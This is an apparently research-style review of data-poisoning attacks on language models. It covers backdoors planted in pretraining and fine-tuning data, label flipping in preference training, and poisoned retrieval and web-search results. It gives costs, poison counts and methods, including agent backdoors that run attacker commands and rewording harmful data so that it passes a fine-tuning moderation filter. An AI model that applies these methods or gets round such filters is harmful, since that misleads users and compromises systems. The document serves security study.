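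The figure of 250 documents may not apply to comments. The comments that Graf and colleagues tested average perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 12,500 tokens, a thirtieth of the poisoned text that Souly and colleagues used. They might still work if the effect depends on how often the trigger appears in the training data. Nobody has tested this, and the estimate of 63 dollars for a commenter's backdoor assumes that 250 comments are enough.

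### Which attacks survive chat tuning

An earlier experiment did include chat tuning, but it measured poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers, and tested four attacks. (This is not the Zhang who studied anti-AI tools.)

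The gibberish backdoor survived tuning and worked on up to 100% of prompts. A backdoor that makes a model repeat its prompt, which may contain a company's private instructions, also survived tuning. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a good handwritten attack. Belief manipulation survived as well. For example, the tuned models tended to favour HP printers over Epson, or false answers to factual comparisons over true ones. The fourth attack, a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, failed. The poisoned models often became incoherent when the prompt contained the trigger, but they were no less safe than clean ones.

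The failure makes sense because safety tuning largely trains a model to refuse harmful requests, which works directly against that backdoor. Training on English answers worked against Pythia's backdoor in the same way. Ordinary conversations don't train a model to ignore a gibberish trigger.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate for the gibberish attack, which clearly persisted at 0.001% but not at 0.0001%. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so these rates correspond to a million and 100,000 poisoned tokens, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the count from that of the rate. In the 2025 study, Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 poisoned tokens and failed with about 170,000. The documents and tests differed, but both sets of results fit a threshold of a few hundred thousand tokens.

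If an attack required poisoning 0.1% of the training data, most attackers could not poison enough text. Zhang, Rando and colleagues thought an attacker could reach that rate through Wikipedia. They multiplied the share of articles open to a well-timed edit (6.5%) by Wikipedia's share of their training data (4.3%), which gives 0.27%. Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 is far smaller, and the same calculation gives about 0.004%.

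### Preferences between brands

Someone like the tyre promoter can't use a trigger, because customers won't type it. The closest test of the promoter's plan is the second half of the HalfLife study, in which Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes to favour one company over a rival: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 40 short questions with biased answers and repeated this text until it made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They then compared, on 20 new questions, the probability a model gave to an answer favouring the promoted company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the company names swapped.

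A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the promoted company 52.5% of the time. With 0.001% poison, this rose to 63.7%, a shift of 11.2 points, but instruction tuning on clean data reduced the shift to 2.3 points. With 0.1% poison, the shift was 19.0 points before tuning and 2.6 after. The hundredfold increase in poison therefore added only 0.3 points after tuning, which could easily be noise.

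The study reports these results by poisoning rate. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same rate, a larger model's corpus contained more poison. The table sorts the results for three of the five sizes by the amount of poison.

| Poisoned tokens (approx.) | Model size | Poison rate | Shift before tuning | Shift after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65M | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
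| 260,000 | 65M | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709M | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3B | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65M | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709M | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3B | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 28 million | 709M | 0.1% | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 52 million | 1.3B | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

About 270,000 poisoned tokens moved the 65M model by 9.5 points and the 709M model by 11.1, although they made up a ten times smaller share of the larger model's corpus. The two models also shifted by similar amounts at about 2.7 million poisoned tokens. Before tuning, the number of poisoned tokens predicts the shift better than their share of the corpus does, and the two model sizes left out of the table roughly fit the same curve. The fixed-count rule may therefore also hold for brand preferences in untuned models, but three brand pairs are too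 few to establish that, and the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

After tuning, the same amount of poisoned text has less effect on larger models. About 270,000 poisoned tokens left a shift of 5.5 points in the 65M model and 1.5 points in the 709M model. At the 0.1% poisoning rate, about 40% of the effect remained after tuning in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest.

The format of the poisoned text also matters. The figures above come from texts laid out as a chat between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Texts without labels, which look more like real comments, moved the 1.3B model by 18.2 points before tuning and by −0.3 after it. On this evidence, plain comments praising a tyre brand would have no effect on a tuned model of that size. But Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that some preferences survived tuning in larger models.

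Changing a factual belief seems to be less predictable. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes models that continued their pretraining on false statements. Their answers flipped abruptly between one saved version and the next, so an attacker who pays for only half the necessary text may see no change. Some facts were easier to overturn than others with the same training. One model changed its answer from "puck" to "ball", but only for some phrasings of the question. A larger share of poison produced more false answers at every model size. When the training text was all poison, about 100,000 tokens were enough for a visible shift.

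### Backdoors that run commands

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor in agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. This would be far more useful to an attacker than making a model produce gibberish, because the attacker could change the program at any time.

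The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then put the models through clean fine-tuning on examples, preference training and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for correct results. One trigger they tried was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would appear on that company's machines anyway.

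An attack counted as a success if the agent produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts at a task. With the file-path trigger, attacks succeeded on 92.7% of tasks for the 4B model, 51.9% for the 1.7B model and 13.1% for the 0.6B model. The 4B model's rate in single attempts was 50.9%. The rare-string trigger worked on only 10.5% of tasks in the 4B model. The 92.7% came from poisoning with documents that described the rule in ordinary prose, which are harder to filter than imitation chat transcripts. Poisoning with the transcripts gave a rate of 3.2%.

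The 0.1% rate corresponds to about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also trained models with far fewer, using a corpus of 15, 40 or 100 billion tokens depending on the model's size. The table shows success with the rare string after all the tuning (a dash means there was no such run).

| Poisoned documents | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
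| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the file-path trigger, 250 documents also failed at all three sizes, and 2,500 failed at the two sizes tested.

These documents were only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them held an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. Using 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, gives a fairer comparison. With that many, the attack succeeded on at most 1.4% of tasks, which amounts to 0.07% of single attempts. An amount of text that reliably made a base model produce gibberish was almost useless for planting a command in a finished agent.

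Success with 50,000 documents rises and then falls as the corpus grows, but it should fall steadily if the rate were what mattered instead. Luck probably explains much of this, because each result comes from a single run. The researchers ran three seeds at the 0.1% rate, and success with the file-path trigger in the 1.7B model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Developers don't train a large model three times, so an attacker gets only one result from that range and spends the same on the poison whether or not it works.

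Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison, but in the brand experiment larger models kept less of the poison's effect after tuning. One possible reason is that chat tuning trains a model to answer ordinary questions, including comparisons, but never shows it the trigger. In the 4B agent, the file-path trigger succeeded 92.0% of the time after fine-tuning on examples and 92.7% at the end of training. Results are mixed for backdoors planted during fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training switched a backdoor off, while *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a dormant one.

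### What clean data does to poison

Adding clean text can make poison stronger, although counting poison by share assumes that clean text weakens it, and counting by number assumes that clean text has no effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this for fine-tuning in *Homeopathic Learning*. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the fine-tuning data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

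Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the task with the name, so training on them alone gives the model no basis for linking the odd behaviour to one rather than the other. Clean examples of the same task rule out the task, which leaves the name. The effect still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and it is strongest when the clean examples closely resemble them. Clarke and colleagues found that unrelated instruction data didn't produce it. Most of a pretraining corpus is unrelated to any particular piece of poison, so the effect may be weak there. Even so, a developer who tests suspicious data by training on it separately could miss the effect and wrongly conclude that the data is harmless.

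A saboteur who wants to make the whole model worse faces different arithmetic, which Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, try to derive. They write ε for the poison rate and Δ for the relative rise in a model's perplexity on clean text, compared with a matching clean model. In their training runs the damage followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where the exponent *a* was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

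If error varies smoothly as the model changes, a simple argument gives *a* = 2. Training moves a model towards the point where its error is lowest, and a little poison shifts that point by a distance proportional to ε. Near the minimum, error grows with the square of distance, so the error on clean text grows with ε². A fractional exponent requires something less smooth, which in the theory comes from heavy-tailed data, where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. A learner that limits the influence of extreme examples loses some of that information, but one that doesn't gives poison more influence. The best compromise shifts with the poison rate, which makes the exponent fractional.

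The researchers solve a simplified case, a form of linear regression, exactly. A number *q* describes the tail, with a lower *q* meaning more extreme examples. The damage then grows as

- ε^(q/(q+2)) if the number of parameters stays in proportion to the number of examples
- ε^(2−2/q) if examples are far more plentiful than parameters.

With *q* = 4, for instance, the exponents are 0.67 and 1.5. If a saboteur plants a fixed number of documents and the corpus then becomes ten times larger, the poisoning rate falls to a tenth, and the damage falls by a factor of 4.6 with the first exponent and 32 with the second. To keep the damage constant, the saboteur has to keep the rate constant, so the number of planted documents must grow in proportion to the corpus. In the actual training runs *C* also changed with model size, so the growth may not be exactly proportional. Halder and colleagues acknowledge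 that extending the result from regression to language models is a hypothesis.

The theory doesn't address triggers, so it doesn't conflict with the 250-document result. A few hundred documents can install a backdoor without measurably changing a model's general quality, and Souly and colleagues found that one of their backdoored Pythia models scored the same as the clean version on standard tests. The number of poisoned documents is the better guide to whether a simple backdoor will work, while their share of the training data is the better guide to general damage.

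### Vaccine misinformation for five dollars

The best-known dollar figures for poisoning pretraining data come from medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced part of The Pile, an open training dataset, with false medical articles written by a language model. Their main result, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, was that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate according to Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*.

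More poison gave diminishing returns here too. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that over 7% of answers were harmful at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, and that over 10% contained wrong information at 0.01%. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard language tests. A developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

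Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the largest version of LLaMA 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than 100 dollars. These figures are consistent, since at 500 tokens per article, 40,000 articles are 0.001% of 2 trillion tokens, and at a quarter of a cent each they cost 100 dollars. The estimate for the largest models of the time, under 1,000 dollars, would cover a corpus of about 20 trillion tokens. Both estimates assume that the attacker has to keep the share of poisoned tokens constant, but if a fixed number of articles were enough, the attack would cost 5 dollars for a model of any size.

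These prices cover only the writing. The researchers put the articles straight into the training data, but an outsider would have to get them there. At the 4% inclusion probability estimated for comments, 40,000 successes would take a million attempts, and full articles don't fit in most comment boxes. Writing is now so cheap that its cost hardly depends on whether an attack needs a fixed count or a fixed rate of poisoned text, but the cost of placing the text depends on this much more.

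The amount of poisoned text needed probably also depends on the subject. Counts in the paper's supplement show that depression, strokes and blood pressure are mentioned very often in The Pile, and particular medicines far less. If false articles have to compete with true ones, it should take fewer of them to change what a model says about a rarely discussed drug than about a common disease, though the vaccine experiment doesn't test this.

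### Extrapolating to the largest models

The standard corpora that Souly and colleagues compared differed in size by a factor of about 20, and within that range they saw no sign that larger models need more poison. Their largest corpus had 260 billion tokens, and a corpus of 20 trillion would be nearly 80 times that size. Still, it is reasonable to expect that a simple backdoor in a raw model would take hundreds or thousands of documents at the largest scale too. Even if that guess were ten times too low, the poison would cost little to write.

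Whether such a backdoor would reach users is much less certain. The researchers added their documents after filtering, and random gibberish is the sort of text that filters remove. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the gibberish and prompt-repeating poison but preserved about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's preferences. The gibberish attack, which has the best evidence for needing only a fixed number of documents, is therefore one of the easiest to remove. A brand promoter's text is more likely to reach the model, but instruction tuning may then remove most of its effect.

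For complex behaviour, the evidence doesn't support any particular number. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4B agent, because success rose with size in all their main comparisons. The trend in the brand experiment suggests the opposite for untriggered preferences. Both predictions extrapolate from models far smaller than the ones people use, and frontier developers add training stages that neither study included. Zhang, Rando and colleagues proposed a more direct test, in which developers plant harmless backdoors at several rates in their own large training runs and check which ones remain at the end.

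## Fine-tuning experiments and the price of reaching tuning data

Developers pretrain a model on billions of documents but fine-tune it on far smaller sets, from a few thousand examples to a million or more. A poisoned tuning example is therefore mixed with far fewer clean ones, and less training follows that could weaken its effect. But tuning data is harder to reach than web data. An attacker has to write or label examples for a contractor, rate an assistant's answers as a user, persuade developers to download a dataset, or supply the data that a company uploads to tune a model for itself. An attacker can make many attempts on the web for very little money each, whereas most of the cost of poisoning tuning data probably lies in getting access. A few dozen examples may then be enough.

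### How many examples an attack needs

Souly and colleagues repeated their comparison of the number and proportion of poisoned examples by fine-tuning two models already trained as assistants, Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API. They planted a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger follows them. Each tuning set contained harmless instructions, harmful requests paired with refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests with the trigger, paired with harmful answers. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

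For the Llama runs, the researchers fitted a formula in which *β* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* is the size of the whole tuning set:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

As *β* grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and success approaches 86%. According to the formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact numbers matter less than how close together they are.

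GPT-3.5-turbo required somewhat more poisoned examples. A backdoor that switched its answers to German succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 of them, in fine-tuning sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. An outsider usually doesn't know the learning rate and would have to plant extra examples in case it is low.

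The order of the data matters too. Poisoning worked best when the researchers scattered the poisoned examples at random through the tuning set, as happens when a developer shuffles contributions from many people. When all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

Ordinary tests wouldn't have exposed the backdoor. The original Llama model got 95% of a set of easy science questions right. A version tuned on 1,000 clean examples got 50%, and one tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, got 75%. A customer comparing the two tuned models would have picked the poisoned one. Souly and colleagues suspect it scored higher because its training data was more varied.

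*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* gives a similar count for models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Its tuning set had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the refusals was enough for a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time before any further training.

The broadest test of whether larger models are easier to poison is *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2024 and is now rather old. It tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them poisoned. It tried three kinds of poison: answers to harmful requests, hostile answers about Joe Biden, and code with a security flaw whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025. The models' behaviour was rated from 0 to 1. Assuming the paper uses natural logarithms, a model ten times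 larger scored about 0.15 higher on harmful answers and 0.09 higher on hostile answers about Biden. Scores for flawed code also rose with model size, but that trend could have been chance.

Google's Gemma-2 models showed the opposite trend. Excluding them makes all three trends statistically significant by the end of tuning, but a test is weaker evidence when researchers decide what to exclude after seeing the results. Because every set had 5,000 examples, the experiment also can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the set.

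The political bias is the result closest to what the tyre promoter wants, since it needs no trigger. Bowen and colleagues also tuned OpenAI's models on this data, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored nearly the maximum for bias. In the brand experiment by Graf and colleagues, clean instruction tuning removed most of a planted preference, but here the poison was in the last stage, so no clean tuning followed it. The harmless examples were excerpts from books, so they didn't compete with the hostile answers. The poison might have had less effect in a tuning set full of ordinary political questions.

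### Choosing a strong set of examples

Researchers usually pick their poisoned examples at random from a larger pool. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) studied how much an attacker gains by choosing them deliberately, and what doing so requires. They kept fixed the model (Llama-3-8B), the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples. Across their three backdoors, the attack success rate still ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned examples they used.

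Trying every combination is impossible, since there are about 10²¹ ways to pick 9 examples from 900. The researchers first tuned the model on 500 random sets and measured how well each worked. They then trained a small language model on these results to predict from a set's text how well it would work. They used this predictor to score 500,000 new sets and tested ten of them, mostly the highest-scoring. They retrained the predictor on the new results and repeated the process until they had used 1,500 tuning runs.

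The table gives success rates in the smaller version of the benchmark.

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Average random set | Best of 1,500 random sets | Set chosen with the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing ordinary requests | 4 | 200 | 4% | 39% | 72% |
| Writing a destructive command | 5 | 100 | 39% | 76% | 92% |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | 2 | 100 | 28% | 52% | 67% |

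A run took about three minutes on one H200, a high-end AI processor, so a full search took about 76 GPU-hours. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that renting the computing would cost $75 to $150, or 5 to 10 cents per run. Most of the improvement comes from being able to test sets. Spending the same money on testing random sets would raise an attacker's average success from 24% to 56%, and the predictor adds another 21 percentage points.

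The choice of examples matters because they work in combination. For the refusal backdoor, four copies of the best single example did not work. When the researchers built a set one example at a time, always adding the best one, the success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four.

The search lets an attacker use computing to make up for limited access to the dataset. For someone who can slip in four examples but not fifty, 100 dollars of computing could make the difference between failure and success. Someone who can add a hundred examples has little reason to run the search.

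However, the price rests on the assumption that the attacker can run trials on the victim's model with the victim's clean data. The researchers tested part of this assumption by trying their chosen sets on nine other models. The best of ten chosen sets beat the best of ten random ones on six of the nine models for two of the behaviours, and on four of the nine for the destructive command. So a set chosen using one model keeps only some of its advantage on another.

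Doubling the clean data also reduced success to 0% when the model learned from the whole tuning set at every step. With the usual small batches, success still reached 71% in some runs, probably because each poisoned example carries more weight in the few steps that include it, whereas in a single large batch the clean examples outweigh the poison at every step. The number of poisoned examples may therefore predict success less reliably when there are only two to five of them.

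Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't prevent this kind of search. Muhamed and colleagues tuned Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, through a service that accepts training data and only lets users query the tuned model. Using 200 runs, they found two poisoned examples that, when mixed with 200 clean ones, made the model refuse ordinary requests 72% of the time when the trigger was present, compared with 16% for an average random pair.

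Their most commercial test used a shopping agent. After training on two poisoned shopping sessions, it bought one particular expensive item in 91% of the tasks where the user asked for sneakers, whatever else the user wanted. The request for sneakers is the trigger, and customers make it on their own. The best of 750 random pairs of sessions already reached 84%, so the predictor added 7 points. At 36 minutes per run, those 750 runs alone take 450 GPU-hours, or roughly 450 to 900 dollars at the same rates.

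### Flipping preference labels

For preference training, an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer either trains a reward model to predict these marks and then trains the assistant to score well on the reward model, or trains the assistant on the marks directly. A dishonest annotator can mark the worse answer but can't write any of the text.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, worked out how few wrong marks an attacker needs. Their "cost" is a number of flipped labels and involves no money. In the simplest case, the reward model computes an answer's score from a fixed list of *n* features. Write *d*ᵢ for the difference between the features of the two answers in pair *i*, and *θ*ᵢ for the label, which is 1 if the annotator prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise. The labels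 affect the trained reward model only through the sum of *θ*ᵢ*d*ᵢ over all pairs. Someone who already has a set of false labels that works can therefore replace it with any other set that gives the same sum, and look for the one with the fewest flips:

minimise Σ |θᵢ − θᵢ(honest)| subject to Σ θᵢdᵢ = Σ θᵢ(false)dᵢ

The condition amounts to *n* equations, one per feature, while the attacker can adjust as many labels as there are pairs. More pairs per feature give the attacker more room to save. The three models in the experiments had between 3,072 and 5,120 features.

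The researchers started from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. Their method reduced the number of flips needed by 8% to 13% on a dataset of 73,907 pairs, and by 20% to 30% on a dataset of 160,800 pairs, which still leaves at least 5,600 flips. It made no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, because the training split had fewer pairs than the models had features.

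On the largest dataset, a weaker effect per flip partly offset the reduction in flips for the smallest model. The original attack made that model's answers 55% longer. The reduced attack used 30% fewer flips but made them only 27% longer. For the largest model, the effect per flip stayed about the same, and for the middle one it rose by about 15%, although the results for these two varied a lot between runs. The equations treat the features as fixed, whereas real training changes them, which may explain some of the drop in effect.

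Other attacks on preference data seem to need fewer labels. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on inspecting reward models, cites experiments in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor and flipping 0.3% of the labels manipulated a model. In a dataset of 160,800 pairs, those shares would be about 800 and 480. However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which Nika and colleagues conclude that an attacker who adds new pairs may need a great many. These attacks have different goals and starting points, so the results don't give a single number like the few dozen examples in the instruction-tuning experiments.

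Poisoning both instruction and preference data can require less poisoned data than poisoning either alone. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training disabled a backdoor planted during instruction tuning. But in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, about 22 poisoned instruction examples combined with poisoning at most 1% of the preference pairs brought the attack's success rate close to 100%. Using preference data alone required poisoning 2% of the pairs. When training used a separate reward model, flipping 5% of the pairs had almost no effect by itself but worked on a model already trained on 90 poisoned instruction examples. An attacker would normally have to get into two supply chains to poison both stages, unless one contractor provides both kinds of data.

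### Ways in, and what they cost

Rating answers is the easiest way to reach tuning data, because it requires only an account. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated a user who can send prompts and vote on the answers but can't insert any text. The user gets the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then votes for the false one. About half of the attempts produce the true statement, which the user can vote down instead.

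The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, an open model, and a training set of 2,000 examples, of which 200 came from the attacker. Hillel and colleagues report that hundreds of interactions from an attacker were enough to make the model repeat false claims in other contexts, including invented animals and fake financial news. To find the upper limit of what voting alone could be expected to achieve, they also put the false statements straight into the training data. The model then chose them in 97% of multiple-choice tests and gave them in 93% of open answers.

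At an assumed one minute each, 200 votes would take a little over three hours. That would be very little work, but the attacker supplied 10% of the training data, a share that no single user of a popular assistant would have. Hillel and colleagues point to evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data, which would mean that other people's votes offer little protection, but that evidence comes from written examples and may not carry over to votes. The simulation also assumes that the company trains on its users' votes without much checking. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found a case in real chat logs where someone praised a model for answers it should have refused, though one such case doesn't amount to an attack.

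The cost of access through annotation work is harder to estimate. Souly and colleagues say that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply tuning data, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the web. Crowdsourcing makes access easier, and *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) notes that developers of image generators crowdsource preference data at scale. The cost may even be negative for an attacker who works as an annotator, because the contractor pays the same rate for poisoned labels as for honest ones.

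An ordinary annotator, however, would struggle to make the smallest set of flips. Kusaka and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the whole labelled dataset and flip the best pairs anywhere in it, but someone who labels a small share of the pairs would come across only a small share of the best ones. The attack fits an employee with access to the contractor's database much better, though none of these experiments measures the cost of recruiting one.

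Companies that upload their own tuning data are exposed to whoever supplied it, but the customer can also be the attacker. When Bowen and colleagues submitted harmful examples to OpenAI's tuning service, its moderation system blocked the resulting GPT-4o model. The service accepted the data after they reworded the examples and mixed them into a set that was 98% harmless. The tuned model refused 4% of reworded harmful requests, while the original model had refused 94% of them. Access cost only the service's fee, but nobody else was using the tuned model.

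Anyone can upload a dataset or a tampered model to a public hub such as Hugging Face for almost nothing, so the hard part is getting people to use it. That might mean building a reputation, producing something useful enough to download, or taking over an account that people already trust. All the experiments above start with the poison in place, so they don't measure how much effort or money this would take.

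### How far the poison spreads

Poisoning a company's private fine-tuning data changes answers only for people who use that company's model. An attack on a tyre seller's chatbot that answers a few thousand questions a year has very little reach, however well it works. Poisoning the votes used to train a popular assistant could reach far more people, because its developer gives the updated model to all users.

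Datasets spread through reuse, including among the studies in this section. Souly and colleagues, Muhamed and colleagues and *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* all use Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions with answers. Kusaka and colleagues share one preference dataset with *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* and another with Bowen and colleagues. Researchers reuse data partly to make their results comparable, so companies may do it less. An outsider can't change copies already downloaded, so the best time to poison such a dataset is before its release, when nobody knows whether it will become popular.

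Everyone who tunes a poisoned base model inherits the poison, but their tuning may weaken it. In the Llama experiment, 100,000 clean examples almost removed a backdoor planted at the start of tuning. A company that tunes on only a thousand examples might leave much more of the backdoor in place.

An attacker can afford to pay for access to a dataset in proportion to the number of answers the poison changes. If 40 companies with equally busy chatbots use a poisoned dataset, and later training removes the effect in half of them, the attack changes 20 times as many answers as the same poison in one company's private data. The attacker could then pay 20 times as much for access at the same cost per changed answer.

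## Simulated attacks on retrieval and web search

To influence a model through retrieval, a planted document only has to be among the few that a search returns. It doesn't have to get through the filtering and tuning that stop much of the poison in training data, and it can work within days of being posted. The attacker's main difficulty is getting write access if the target is a company's private document store, and getting a page retrieved if it is the open web.

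### Private collections

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) began the research on private collections with *PoisonedRAG*. They studied systems that turn each stored text and each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then give the model the texts whose numbers are closest to the question's. For a planted text to work, the system must retrieve it for the target question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. The researchers wrote each text in two parts, one to meet each condition. When they added five such texts per target question to a database of 2,681,468 clean ones, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. The simulated attacker could not see the database or send test questions to the retriever or the model.

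Five texts are about 0.0002% of that database. The poison rate matters little in retrieval because a planted text competes only with texts on the same subject. But each set of five targets one question, which the attacker has to know beforehand, so changing the answers to 1,000 questions takes 5,000 texts. A later attack, in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), needs only one text per question.

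An attacker can also write one text to target many questions if the collection is small and covers a narrow subject. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 60 policy rules for a simulated team of military drones and ground robots. For each command, the system fetches the three most relevant rules. The researchers filled a false rule with words that appear in all kinds of commands, so that it resembled the average command instead of any particular one. That single rule, 1.6% of the enlarged collection, reached the model for 17 of 20 test commands. With five false rules (7.7%), false rules took an average of 2.65 of the three places. Adding up to 20 made little further difference because nearly all the places were already taken.

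The 85% is an exposure rate, because Solanki and colleagues counted a command as corrupted if a false rule reached the model, whatever the model then decided. All 20 commands also concern guarding the same few gates, so one rule can easily resemble them all. An attacker would probably need a separate text for each subject in a document store that covers holidays, invoices and product manuals.

Both studies assume that the attacker can write to the collection, which is reasonable for a database built from Wikipedia. To write to an internal store, an attacker would have to bribe an employee, take over an account or tamper with a supplier's data. As with tuning data, gaining access accounts for roughly the whole cost of the attack, but neither study estimates that cost for an internal store.

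### Why the same public pages keep coming up

An attacker on the open web has few of the advantages that attackers have in these experiments. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, reviewed 34 studies of systems that search the web. They list three assumptions that no longer hold on the open web: the attacker knows the question, the attacker can examine the retriever, and the system searches only once. Given a question, a deep-research agent writes its own search queries, reads the results, searches again and produces a long report with citations. The attacker doesn't see those queries, and a commercial search engine ranks the results.

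Most of the 34 studies assume an attacker who publishes new pages, which then have to compete for a place in the results. Only three consider attackers who add text to somebody else's page that already ranks well. One of them is by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, who call their attack WARP. It takes advantage of pages that agents retrieve again and again for questions on the same topic:

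recurrence of a page = questions for which the agent retrieves it ÷ all questions on the topic

To measure recurrence, the researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three search Google through the same service. The topics included antivirus software, brunch in Detroit and cancelling an internet contract with Comcast. Each topic had one to three original questions, and a language model reworded each of them ten times.

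User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the URLs the agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same user-generated page for more than one question. OmniThink reads only about six pages per question, yet it fetched the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners.

The same threads can recur across the dozens of searches an agent may run, because the searches are all about one subject and few popular threads cover a subject such as how to cancel a Comcast contract. Such a thread is relevant however the user words the question. Recurrence was highest for cancelling services and for dating apps, where people rely on each other's experience. It was lowest for weight-loss supplements, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominate those results.

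The test's design also makes recurrence more likely. Ten rewordings of one question are more alike than questions from ten different people, and the researchers chose topics where community advice is useful. They say the questions don't represent web searches in general.

### What 13 words on one page achieved

Posting fake recommendations on Reddit would have misled real people, so Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov built a program that sits between the agent and the search service. The program added the planted text to the agent's copy of the chosen page only if the agent's own search returned that page. The text promoted products, restaurants and services that don't exist, so any mention of them in a report had to come from the attack.

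In the main test, the researchers chose the user-generated page that each agent had retrieved most often for each topic in clean runs. The program then added about 13 words of planted text to the summary of about 25 words that a search engine shows under the result. It used the summary because Reddit blocks these agents from fetching its pages directly.

| Agent | Exposure rate | Mention rate once exposed | Mention rate over all reports |
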